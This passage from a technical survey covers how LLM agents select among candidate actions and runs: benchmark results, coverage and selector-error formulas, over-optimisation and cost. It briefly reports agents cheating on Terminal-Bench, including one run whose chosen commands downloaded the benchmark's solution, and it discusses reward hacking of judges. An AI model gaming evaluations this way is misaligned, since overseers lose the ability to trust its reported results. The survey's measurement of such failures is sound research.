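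### What changed in the runs

The average run fell from 65–70 turns to about 41 with four candidates and 34–37 with eight. Part of the drop came from the selectors favouring actions that chain several shell commands, so more was done in each turn.

Compared with a random pick from the same pools, the selectors chose more actions that edit a file or run a test. They chose fewer malformed calls, repeated commands and actions that only read files, though the difference in repeated commands was not statistically significant for K2-Horizon.

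Bhandari and colleagues also used a DeepSeek model to check 360 runs on 36 hard tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. It flagged looping, meaning at least three repeats of the same failed action, in 24 percent of K2-Horizon's ordinary runs and 8 to 10 percent of its runs with selection. For Qwen3.6, the share fell from 42 percent to about 25 percent. With selection, the average number of flagged behaviours in failed runs also fell, from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6 and from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon.

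Some of this improvement probably comes from the selector's instructions to penalise candidates that repeat a failed action or submit too early. Nobody tested whether giving the generator the same advice would have helped. The 36 tasks were also ones that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without selection, which makes its ordinary runs look worse than usual but can't explain the result for Qwen3.6.

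In one successful case, the task limited every directory to 30 files or folders. Three of Qwen3.6's four ordinary runs failed because they put 330 folders into a single directory, having checked only that each folder held no more than 30 files. With selection, two of the eight candidates at the fifth turn were scripts for the task. Kimi K3 calculated that one of them would put 31 items in the top directory and chose the other, and the run passed.

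Selection by Kimi K3 also led to failure on a data-merging task that Qwen3.6 had solved in all four ordinary runs. The report had to use the labels `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`, and six of the eight candidates used them. Kimi K3 picked a candidate that used `a`, `b` and `c`, because it would run its script immediately and the only other candidate that would do so seemed likely to crash. The chosen script crashed anyway. The agent repaired it and checked the report against its own wrong labels, and Kimi K3 then approved the submission because the check had passed. By then there was no correct report to choose, whereas a selector comparing finished runs would probably have had several.

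Selecting for progress can also favour shortcuts. In one run, the selector chose a series of commands that downloaded the benchmark's solution. A separate check flagged cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and the rate was similar with and without selection.

### How good does the selector have to be?

These results leave open whether a model can improve its own runs. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mid-Harness*, an NVIDIA study, using TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. They ran it three times on each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, a benchmark designed for quicker testing.

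| Selector | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate that parses | Not tested | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Distilled TMAX-9B, pairwise | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without selection, TMAX-9B solved 50.0 percent of tasks. A structural filter alone did not improve this, so malformed calls were not what limited this generator's score. Having a judge read all eight candidates at once hardly helped, while having it compare them in pairs added almost five percentage points.

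Selector quality mattered far more than the number of candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 18 points using the weakest of the three judging methods, so the pools must have contained many good actions that TMAX-9B failed to recognise. Some of the gain also comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's own skill at terminal work, since each of its choices guides the run.

The *distilled* selector is a copy of TMAX-9B trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol on about 117,000 of Sol's comparisons between pairs of actions. The generator stayed unchanged. Training closed only part of the gap. Asking the distilled selector five times per pair lowered the score to 53.4 percent.

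The smaller gains are uncertain. When TMAX-9B chooses for itself in pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 10.2. With the distilled selector, it runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.9. Kang and colleagues made six such comparisons across three model sizes, and only the distilled 9B and 27B selectors had intervals entirely above zero.

Selecting at every turn also raised scores on other benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, improved from 50.9 to 56.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it chose among its own actions. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, TMAX-9B gained only two or three successes in 150 runs. Kwok and colleagues also applied their scoring method turn by turn. With nine candidates instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.7 to 55.7 percent on TauBench, one of the few benchmarks here outside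 coding and terminal work.

Kang and colleagues also examined the distilled selector's remaining errors by comparing its choices with GPT-5.6 Sol's and having another model pick out the disagreements that were clear mistakes. About two-thirds of these mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The selector agreed with Sol on the best candidate 68 percent of the time in the first four turns but 54 percent between turns 17 and 32, when it has more history to track. A trial run would settle many of the questions about commands, but per-turn selection is most useful where no trial is possible.

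### Choosing among finished runs

Once the runs are finished, the selector no longer has to predict anything, but it still misses many correct answers. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the selector in their method, which compares runs by expected score in a pivot tournament.

| Benchmark and pool | Random choice | Selected run | Oracle selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
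| SWE-bench Verified, one run each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is three more tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, comparing selection with random choice makes selection look more useful than it is, because the three models' scores differ slightly. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8 percent alone, and selecting among all three models solved only about seven more of the 500 problems. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, selecting among five runs by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score from 70.2 to 73.3 percent.

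Gains were larger when the starting point was weaker and the pool was bigger. In the Terminal-Bench test with 20 runs per task, the average run solved 52.6 percent of the tasks, while selecting a run by comparing all pairs reached 67.4 percent.

Selecting among whole runs can also fail to help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models as general-purpose agents, on requests from more than one domain. More runs didn't consistently improve results, because the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their own runs had succeeded. Letting each agent work for longer didn't consistently help either.

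### Direct comparisons

Few studies test both designs with the same generator. Zainullina and colleagues did, using their trained critic for both designs on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. At each turn, the critic estimated $Q$ for every candidate. After the runs finished, it scored each run's last action, which amounts to predicting whether the run had solved the problem. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* compared the designs on 165 questions from GAIA, using a general model to select from four candidates.

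| Generator | No selection | Per turn | Whole run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, coding | 22.8% | 32.4% | 32.3% with 5 runs, 37.6% with 10 | 40.0% with 5 runs, 44.1% with 10 |
| GPT-4o, coding | 22.0% | 29.2% | 34.0% with 5 runs | 40.0% with 5 runs |
| GPT-4.1, GAIA | 55.8% | 58.8% | 63.0% with 4 runs | Not tested |

Whole-run selection did as well or better in each case. The scores are low by today's standards, but each row compares the methods on the same generator. On all 500 problems, the Qwen model reached 40.8 percent with eight candidates per turn and 15 runs.

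In the coding tests, part of the improvement came before the critic made any choice. If a run ended without submitting a patch, usually because it had run out of context, Zainullina and colleagues restarted it up to ten times. This rule alone raised the Qwen model's score from 16.2 to 22.8 percent, the baseline in the table. It is a form of whole-run selection that needs no model to judge the work.

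GAIA is well suited to whole-run selection because its questions have short answers that are easy to compare, and repeating a web search rarely changes anything. Per-turn selection scored higher on the hardest questions, 38.5 percent against 30.8. The paper takes this as a sign that exploring more at each step helps with complex tasks, but the difference is only two of the 26 questions at that level. Beam search, which keeps several partial runs going at once, scored only 57.0 percent. It also relies on the selector's judgement of unfinished work.

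### Using both

Kang and colleagues combined per-turn selection from eight candidates with two methods that work on whole runs. In one, the untrained TMAX model picks the best of three finished runs. In the other, sequential refinement, a summary of one run guides the next. The table shows results on TerminalBench-Lite for three sizes of TMAX.

| Per-turn selector | Whole-run method | 4B | 9B | 27B |
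|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| None | Best of three | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
| None | Refinement | 41.5% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Untrained | None | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Untrained | Best of three | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| Untrained | Refinement | 44.2% | 56.8% | 74.1% |
| Distilled | None | 43.9% | 57.1% | 76.2% |
| Distilled | Best of three | 46.9% | 66.3% | 80.6% |
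| Distilled | Refinement | 46.6% | 60.2% | 75.9% |

Distilled per-turn selection with the best of three runs scored highest at every model size. For the 9B model, it reached 66.3 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the best of seven ordinary runs. Without per-turn selection, further rounds of refinement barely improved the score, which was 55.1, 56.5 and 55.8 percent after one, two and three rounds.

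When the 4B model chose among its own ordinary runs, its choices solved 34 of the 98 tasks (34.7 percent), while a random choice would be expected to solve 38 (38.8 percent). The difference of four tasks could be chance, but the result gives no reason to trust a model of this size to judge its own finished work.

A statistical model from Wang and colleagues, built to compare large groups of independent agents with teams, suggests why per-turn and end-of-task selection combine well. The model separates the average quality of the attempts from the spread between them. Choosing the best of several finished attempts exploits the spread but doesn't raise the average. Per-turn selection raises the average, and in the NVIDIA tests it left most of the spread in place. The gap between three-run coverage and the average score was 19.4 points for ordinary 9B runs and 18.4 points with distilled per-turn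 selection.

The whole-run selector's recovery also rose, from about 26 percent on ordinary 9B runs to 50 percent on runs with distilled per-turn selection, although the same untrained model chose in both cases. Better runs may be easier to judge, but the difference is only about four tasks, so it needs a larger test.

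## Why does a larger pool stop helping, and when does it hurt?

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct candidate, but the selector still has to pick it, so the selector's error rates limit accuracy. Accuracy can even fall as the pool grows if the highest-scoring candidates are often wrong.

### Coverage for a single task

Suppose the generator solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. One candidate is wrong with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is therefore

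$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, coverage is 30 percent for one candidate, 76 percent for four and 94 percent for eight. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points for the second candidate to 2.5 for the eighth, because a new candidate only helps if all the earlier ones were wrong.

In practice $p$ is unknown. A developer can sample $m$ candidates, count the $c$ correct ones and put $c/m$ into the formula, but this gives too low an answer on average. It amounts to drawing from the $m$ candidates with replacement, so the same wrong candidate can come up twice. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, gave the estimator that is now standard:

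$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Pass@k is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ candidates that contain no correct one. If two of eight candidates are correct, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain neither, so pass@4 is 79 percent. The simpler method, which treats each of the four draws as an independent 25 percent chance of success, gives 68 percent.

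### Why coverage rises more slowly across many tasks

The formula applies to one task at a time. Using a benchmark's average $p$ overstates coverage, because easy tasks gain little from extra candidates and hard tasks need a great many.

In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempts 128 competition maths problems and succeeds on an average of 27 percent of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give at least one correct answer on 96 percent of them. The measured figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

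A simple case shows how slow the rise can be. If the tasks' values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that remains unsolved after $n$ tries is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With eight candidates, 11 percent of these tasks remain unsolved, compared with 0.4 percent if every task had $p = 0.5$. Each halving of the unsolved share requires roughly twice as many candidates.

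*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, drew attention to this pattern. They found that in maths, code and formal proofs, coverage grew roughly as a power law in the number of samples, while the accuracy of majority voting and reward models levelled off far below it. In Iyengar's analysis of their data, coverage on the maths problems eventually reaches 98 percent, but majority-vote accuracy stays near 43 percent.

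### The ceiling set by selector errors

Suppose a selector accepts correct candidates with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the program releases one accepted candidate at random. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. Among accepted candidates, the correct share is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

This share doesn't depend on $n$. A larger pool only makes it more likely that the selector accepts something. If $s = pt + (1-p)f$ is the chance that it accepts any one candidate, the chance of releasing a correct answer is

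$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the formula gives these results:

| Pool size | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Correct answer released, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Correct answer released, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 41.0% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 52.1% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 56.0% | 33.7% | 13.1% |
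| 32 | 100.0% | 56.3% | 80.6% | 13.6% |

On the harder task, going from eight candidates to 32 raises coverage by 47 points and accuracy by half a point.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The generator's odds of being right are $p/(1-p)$, and the selector multiplies them by $t/f$, which is 3 here. This turns odds of 3 to 7 into 9 to 7, but odds of 1 to 19 into only 3 to 19. Reducing $f$ helps much more than raising $t$. On the harder task, accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling from 14 to 15 percent, while accepting 3 percent of wrong candidates instead of 30 would raise it to 61 percent.

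False acceptances matter little in small pools if they are rare. Iyengar proves that they reduce the chance of success by at most $nf$. With eight candidates and an $f$ of 0.005, the loss is at most four percentage points.

The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, that $t$ and $f$ are the same for all of them, and that releasing nothing counts as a failure.

### Errors shared between candidates or judges

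Candidates for one request often contain the same mistake, and a judge that accepts it once will probably accept it again. In the meeting example, a judge that mistakes 11 December for a Thursday will accept every Friday candidate.

In that case $f$ varies from task to task. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong candidate on 30 percent of tasks and none on the rest, so that $f$ still averages 0.3. With $p = 0.3$, the ceiling is 100 percent on the unaffected tasks and 28 percent on the affected ones, or 78 percent overall, compared with 56 percent when errors are spread evenly. But on the affected tasks the selector is no better than a random pick, however large the pool is.

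Judges' error rates also depend on task difficulty, so forecasts based on the average $t$ and $f$ can be wrong. Iyengar recommends keeping candidates and verdicts grouped by test task when predicting results.

Asking more judges, or asking the same judge again, helps only if their errors differ. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can also lower the ceiling. Suppose each call accepts a correct candidate 90 percent of the time. Half of the wrong candidates are plausible, and each call accepts these 60 percent of the time but never accepts the rest, which are obviously wrong. A single call then accepts 90 percent of correct candidates and 30 percent of wrong ones, so $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, as before. With very many votes, the majority accepts all the correct candidates but also all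 the plausible wrong ones, so $f$ rises to 0.5 and the ceiling at $p = 0.3$ drops from 56 to 46 percent.

In general, $k$ votes lower the ceiling if they multiply false acceptances by more than they multiply correct ones:

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{t_k}{t_1}$$

Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### When a wrong action is worse than none

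With the random pick described above, a larger pool never lowers the share of tasks solved, but it turns some refusals into wrong answers. For a tool-using model, taking a wrong action can be worse than not acting.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with short Python problems. They filtered programs with the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then used much larger test suites to decide which of the passing programs were really correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests, which contained no decimals, but failed the larger suite.

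They describe the effect of repeated attempts with a simple model of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with an average success rate of 87 percent, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 13 percent. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75 percent of wrong ones. The program keeps sampling until a candidate passes. These are the chances at each attempt, if the tests have rejected all the earlier ones:

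| Attempt | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong | Correct share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 38% |

Later passes are less reliable because most of the easy tasks are finished by then, so a task still open after two rejections is almost certainly hard.

If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when the share of passes that are correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$. When the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and the program should stop after two attempts. When the harm is ten times the good, the threshold is 91 percent and the program shouldn't try at all. These results ignore the cost of computing, which would lower the best number of attempts further.

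Stroebl and colleagues sampled 200 programs per HumanEval problem and shuffled their order 1,000 times. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models, and the paper doesn't explain this difference.

The paper also found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. For some models, they were wrong so often that even unlimited sampling couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that selectors accept a larger share of the wrong candidates when the generator is stronger. A strong model's mistakes are more plausible, so $f$ is higher, but it makes fewer of them. With $t = 0.9$, a weak generator with $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$ has a ceiling of 79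 percent, while a strong one with $p = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$ has a ceiling of 92 percent.

These experiments used human-written tests, which a deployed system seldom has, and models that are now old. The arithmetic applies to any filter that sometimes accepts wrong outputs, but the best number of attempts has to be measured for each system.

### Over-optimisation

Most pipelines return the candidate with the highest score instead of picking at random among the accepted ones. Accuracy can then fall as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that scores much higher than its quality warrants. This is called *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

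Suppose a judge scores tool calls out of ten. A few candidates come with a long, confident explanation, and the judge gives these a ten whether or not the call is right:

| Score | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Correct share at this score, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 75% | 15% | 68% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 10% |

Let $R_b$ be the share of candidates that score $b$ or less, $R_{b^-}$ the share that score below $b$, and $q_b$ the correct share at score $b$. The highest score in the pool is $b$ with probability $R_b^n - R_{b^-}^n$, so the accuracy is

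$$\sum_b \left(R_b^n - R_{b^-}^n\right) q_b$$

Accuracy rises from 30 percent with one candidate to 52 percent with four and 54 percent with eight, then falls to 37 percent with 32 and 30 percent with 100. A pool of 100 nearly always contains a candidate with a score of ten, and candidates with that score are no more accurate than one picked at random.

A test with pools of up to eight candidates would have shown only improvement. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that results with small pools generally can't predict results with large ones. Small and large pools depend on different parts of the selector's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates it accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts as the threshold moves.

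### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often measure how much selection changes a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is expressed in nats. This is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the released output is under selection than under the generator alone. For best-of-n, researchers can calculate it without knowing the task or the selector.

Let $F$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. If there are no ties, selecting the best of $n$ multiplies that output's probability by $nF^{n-1}$. The average of $\log F$ over selected outputs is $-1/n$, so the divergence is

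$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.20 nats for eight candidates and 2.50 for 32. Beirami and colleagues, in a paper presented in 2025, proved that it is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. The true value can be lower because outputs can repeat, as short tool calls often do. If a generator writes the correct call 70 percent of the time and the selector always prefers it, choosing from eight candidates shifts the output distribution by only 0.36 nats.

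In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they selected with a smaller model, the large model's score at first rose with the pool size and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed the curve

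$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With larger reward models trained on more data, $d$ could increase further before the score declined. The divergence alone can't show whether selection has improved the output, because the same 1.20 nats can come from better answers or from longer explanations.

### The theory of Huang and colleagues, and their remedy

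Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why errors can grow with the pool. Let $\varepsilon$ be a reward model's root-mean-square error over the generator's ordinary outputs. Selecting from $n$ candidates makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on selected outputs is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model could be off by an average of 0.10 with four candidates and 0.40 with 64.

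They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy that gives good answers. Apart from a constant factor, the quality lost is at most

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

$R$ is the highest possible reward, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy gives only correct answers and otherwise behaves like the generator, $C$ is $1/p$. As the pool grows, the left-hand term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while the right-hand term grows because the reward model's errors matter more. Ignoring the logarithm, the best pool size is proportional to $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the reward model's error makes the best pool about 1.6 times as large.

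This is a worst-case guarantee, and real reward models may do much better. But Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n does lose about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ in some cases, and that even the best choice of $n$ can't always match what a better selection rule achieves with the same reward model.

Their remedy, *inference-time pessimism*, stops the very highest scores from deciding everything. It works as follows:

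1. The program samples $n$ answers and scores each one.
2. It gives an answer with score $r$ the weight $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$. The developer sets $\beta$, and the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 1.
3. It samples new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. It returns the first accepted answer. If it accepts none of the $n$ new answers, it returns one further sample.

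A small $\beta$ concentrates the choice on the top scores, and a large one keeps it closer to the generator's ordinary output. In the example with the long explanations, if scores are divided by ten and $\beta = 0.1$, the output chosen from a large pool would score ten about 22 percent of the time and eight about 78 percent. Accuracy would approach 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for choosing the highest score from that pool and about 55 percent for best-of-n at its best pool size.

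On grade-school maths problems, best-of-n with a public reward model first improved on the generator and then got worse as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic rule levelled off. The main difficulty with the pessimistic rule is choosing $\beta$, because the best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown. The rule also samples two sets of answers and sometimes deliberately releases a lower-scoring answer. This randomness could be hard to justify to a user when the action is a payment or a deletion.

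### Evidence that larger pools can still help

The decline doesn't always occur at the pool sizes most developers can afford. Zhang and colleagues tried pools of 4, 8, 20 and 40 on their medical and science questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and a separate model graded the winner. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and pool size. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40.

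These results show no sign of over-optimisation. If answer quality were normally distributed, the best of 40 answers would exceed the average by 2.1 times as much as the best of four. The measured gain was 2.2 times as large with 40 answers as with four, so the judges were apparently no worse at choosing from the larger pool.

As in the revision experiment, the generators were small and the judge had a marking scheme. The grader used the same scheme, so a high score was less likely to reflect something irrelevant.

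The same judges did worse with unfinished answers. When they chose among partial answers as Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, the model scored between 40.5 and 54.8 on science, below the 55.1 it got for one ordinary answer. Larger pools reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, trained three coding agents at NVIDIA and made 32 runs per problem on SWE-bench Verified. They tried four publicly available selectors, which judge runs without a marking scheme. Each selector predicts "yes" or "no" for a run and uses the probability of "yes" as the run's score. The table gives each agent's result with its best selector.

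| Agent | Average run | Selected run | Oracle selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-HERO 7B | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
| SWE-HERO 14B | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
| SWE-HERO 32B | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |

Selection helped all three agents, but the selected run still scored 15 to 18 points below the oracle. The gap was still widening between 16 and 32 runs, so the extra runs added correct patches faster than the selectors could find them. The recovery figures are slightly too high because the best selector was chosen on the same problems used to measure recovery.

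Tool-use results are mixed too. In the IBM tests, selecting from 32 candidates lowered some models' multi-turn scores. Bhandari and colleagues found that K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight candidates per turn than with four.

### Limiting the pool and raising the ceiling

Capping $n$ is the simplest protection. By the formula for accepted candidates, a pool of five gets within 5 percent of the ceiling when $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. Lowering $p$ to 0.05 raises the required pool to eight, and also lowering $f$ to 0.01 raises it to 54. A more accurate selector therefore justifies a larger pool.

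A developer can find a suitable cap on pool size by sampling 32 candidates for each of a few hundred test requests, labelling them, and repeatedly drawing smaller pools from them. The test should include the largest pool the developer might use, since smaller pools may not reveal a decline that starts at larger sizes.

Iyengar offers a more formal method called SPLIT. It fits the selection formulas to a labelled pilot, usually with 8 to 64 samples per task, then chooses the generators, the pool size and the number of judge calls. On unseen tasks, its choices scored within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT is better at ranking set-ups than at forecasting their scores, and for top-score selection its forecasts were no better than those from fitting a curve to the results.

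The other remedies change the selector. The table shows their effect on the ceiling:

| Selector | t | f | Ceiling, p = 0.3 | Ceiling, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 56% | 14% |
| Two judges that make the same errors | 0.90 | 0.30 | 56% | 14% |
| Two judges with independent errors, both must accept | 0.81 | 0.09 | 79% | 32% |
| Filter that removes two-thirds of the wrong candidates the judge would accept | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% | 32% |
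| Judge with a stricter threshold | 0.50 | 0.05 | 81% | 34% |

**Mixed scorers** should fail in different ways, and two language models may not differ enough. Combining a judge with a test or a comparison of database states is more promising, because these methods tend to fail for different reasons. The same applies to mixing generators. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly struggle with the same maths problems (their success rates have a correlation of 0.80), so the second model adds fewer new solutions to the pool than its overall accuracy would suggest.

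**Abstention** means releasing nothing when no candidate scores high enough. With the stricter threshold in the table, $p = 0.3$ and eight candidates, the program releases a correct answer 65 percent of the time, a wrong one 15 percent and nothing 20 percent. With the original judge, it releases a correct answer 56 percent of the time and a wrong one 44 percent. Stricter thresholds also make better use of large pools, because the program can reject many correct candidates and still have others to release. But a high threshold doesn't protect against wrong candidates that get the highest scores.

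**A stronger filter** raises the limit on best-of-n accuracy only if it removes wrong candidates that the judge would otherwise accept. Comparing the calendar before and after a trial run can do this. *T1* (2025), a study of small models that use tools to check answers, proves a simple version of this claim. When a generator is right half the time, making the selector better at recognising wrong answers improves best-of-n for every pool of two or more.

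## What does the pipeline cost, and when is it worth paying?

In the worked example below, choosing among eight candidates costs between three and ten times as much as a single answer. The extra cost is worth paying when a wrong action does real damage. Otherwise, judging only the doubtful turns or using a better model is usually better.

### The cost of one decision

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Many also discount *cached* input, which is prompt text that their servers have recently processed and can reuse. One decision costs

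$$C = L\,\big(a + (n-1)\,b\big) + n\,m\,c + k\,e + J\,(L_J\,a + m_J\,c)$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the prices of a new input token, a cached input token and an output token. Without caching, $b$ equals $a$. The prompt has $L$ tokens and each of the $n$ candidates has $m$. The software test-runs $k$ candidates at a cost of $e$ each, and makes $J$ judge calls with $L_J$ input tokens and $m_J$ output tokens.

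Suppose a million tokens cost 1 dollar as new input, 10 cents as cached input and 5 dollars as output. The calendar assistant has a 20,000-token prompt and writes 500 tokens per candidate. A listwise judge reads the prompt and all eight candidates, which is 24,000 tokens at the new-input price, and writes 300 tokens. Trial runs on a copy of the calendar cost almost nothing, so the totals exclude them.

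| Item | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt eight times | 3.40 cents | 16.00 cents |
| Writing eight candidates | 2.00 cents | 2.00 cents |
| One judge call | 2.55 cents | 2.55 cents |
| Total | 7.95 cents | 20.55 cents |
| Compared with one answer (2.25 cents) | 3.5 times | 9.1 times |

Eight simultaneous requests may all miss the cache, because a server can't reuse a prompt it hasn't finished processing. The software can avoid this by sending one request first and the other seven a moment later.

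The form of judging can affect the cost more than the pool size does. With cached candidate prompts and 300-token verdicts, the total is 23 cents with a pointwise judge and 68 cents with a judge that compares all pairs. If the judge's calls also share a cached context, the totals fall to about 10 and 20 cents.

In a long task, caching makes single answers cheaper too, because each turn's prompt repeats most of the previous one. If 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens are already in the cache, one answer costs 0.63 cents and the pipeline with its uncached listwise judge costs 6.3 cents, ten times as much. Caching can therefore lower the pipeline's cost but raise it relative to the cost of a single answer.

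### What a gain has to be worth

The cost of each additional correct decision is the extra cost per decision divided by the rise in accuracy. With caching, the pipeline adds 5.7 cents per decision, so each additional correct decision costs $1.90 if accuracy rises by three percentage points and $5.70 if it rises by one.

That is too much for a weather lookup, which the user can repeat. It may be reasonable for a calendar change if someone would otherwise spend five minutes fixing a mistake, and it is easily justified for a large refund. To judge whether selection is worthwhile, developers need the accuracy gain for their own generator and selector, because a gain measured on a weaker model would make selection look more worthwhile than it is.

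### Delay

If the candidates and their trial runs proceed in parallel, the delay is

$$T = \max_i\,(g_i + x_i) + \sum_s \max_j h_{s,j}$$

where $g_i$ is the time to write candidate $i$, $x_i$ is the time for its trial run, and $h_{s,j}$ is the time for judge call $j$ in stage $s$. Most forms of judging have one stage, and the pivot tournament has two.

If the judge waits for every candidate, the slowest one determines the delay. Suppose each candidate normally takes three seconds but has a 5 percent chance of taking ten. A pool of eight then has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one slow candidate. If the judge starts once any six have finished, the chance of a ten-second wait falls below 1 percent, but the dropped candidates may be the ones with the most careful reasoning.

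Kang and colleagues estimated delay in a similar way, by adding up the length of the longest output at each parallel stage. With eight candidates per turn, pairwise judging with written reasons added about 26,600 tokens to this total over a run, while the other two forms added at most 1,300. At 100 tokens per second, that is over four minutes compared with at most 13 seconds.

Ta and colleagues measured delays from revision rather than selection. Review and revision raised the average time for a single tool call from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds, and the slowest 5 percent took more than 22 seconds. The average τ²-Bench dialogue grew from 159 to 384 seconds. Both results work out to roughly five or six seconds per review. A selector that writes out its reasoning might take about as long as one review, in addition to the wait for the slowest candidate.

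### Measured costs of selecting at every turn

Bhandari and colleagues counted the output tokens in an average Terminal-Bench run. These are their figures with Kimi K3 as the selector:

| Generator | Candidates | Turns | Generator output | Selector output | Total output compared with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 69.5 | 72,000 | None | 1.0 times |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 41.0 | 196,000 | 67,000 | 3.6 times |
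| K2-Horizon | 8 | 33.9 | 334,000 | 69,000 | 5.6 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 64.9 | 50,000 | None | 1.0 times |
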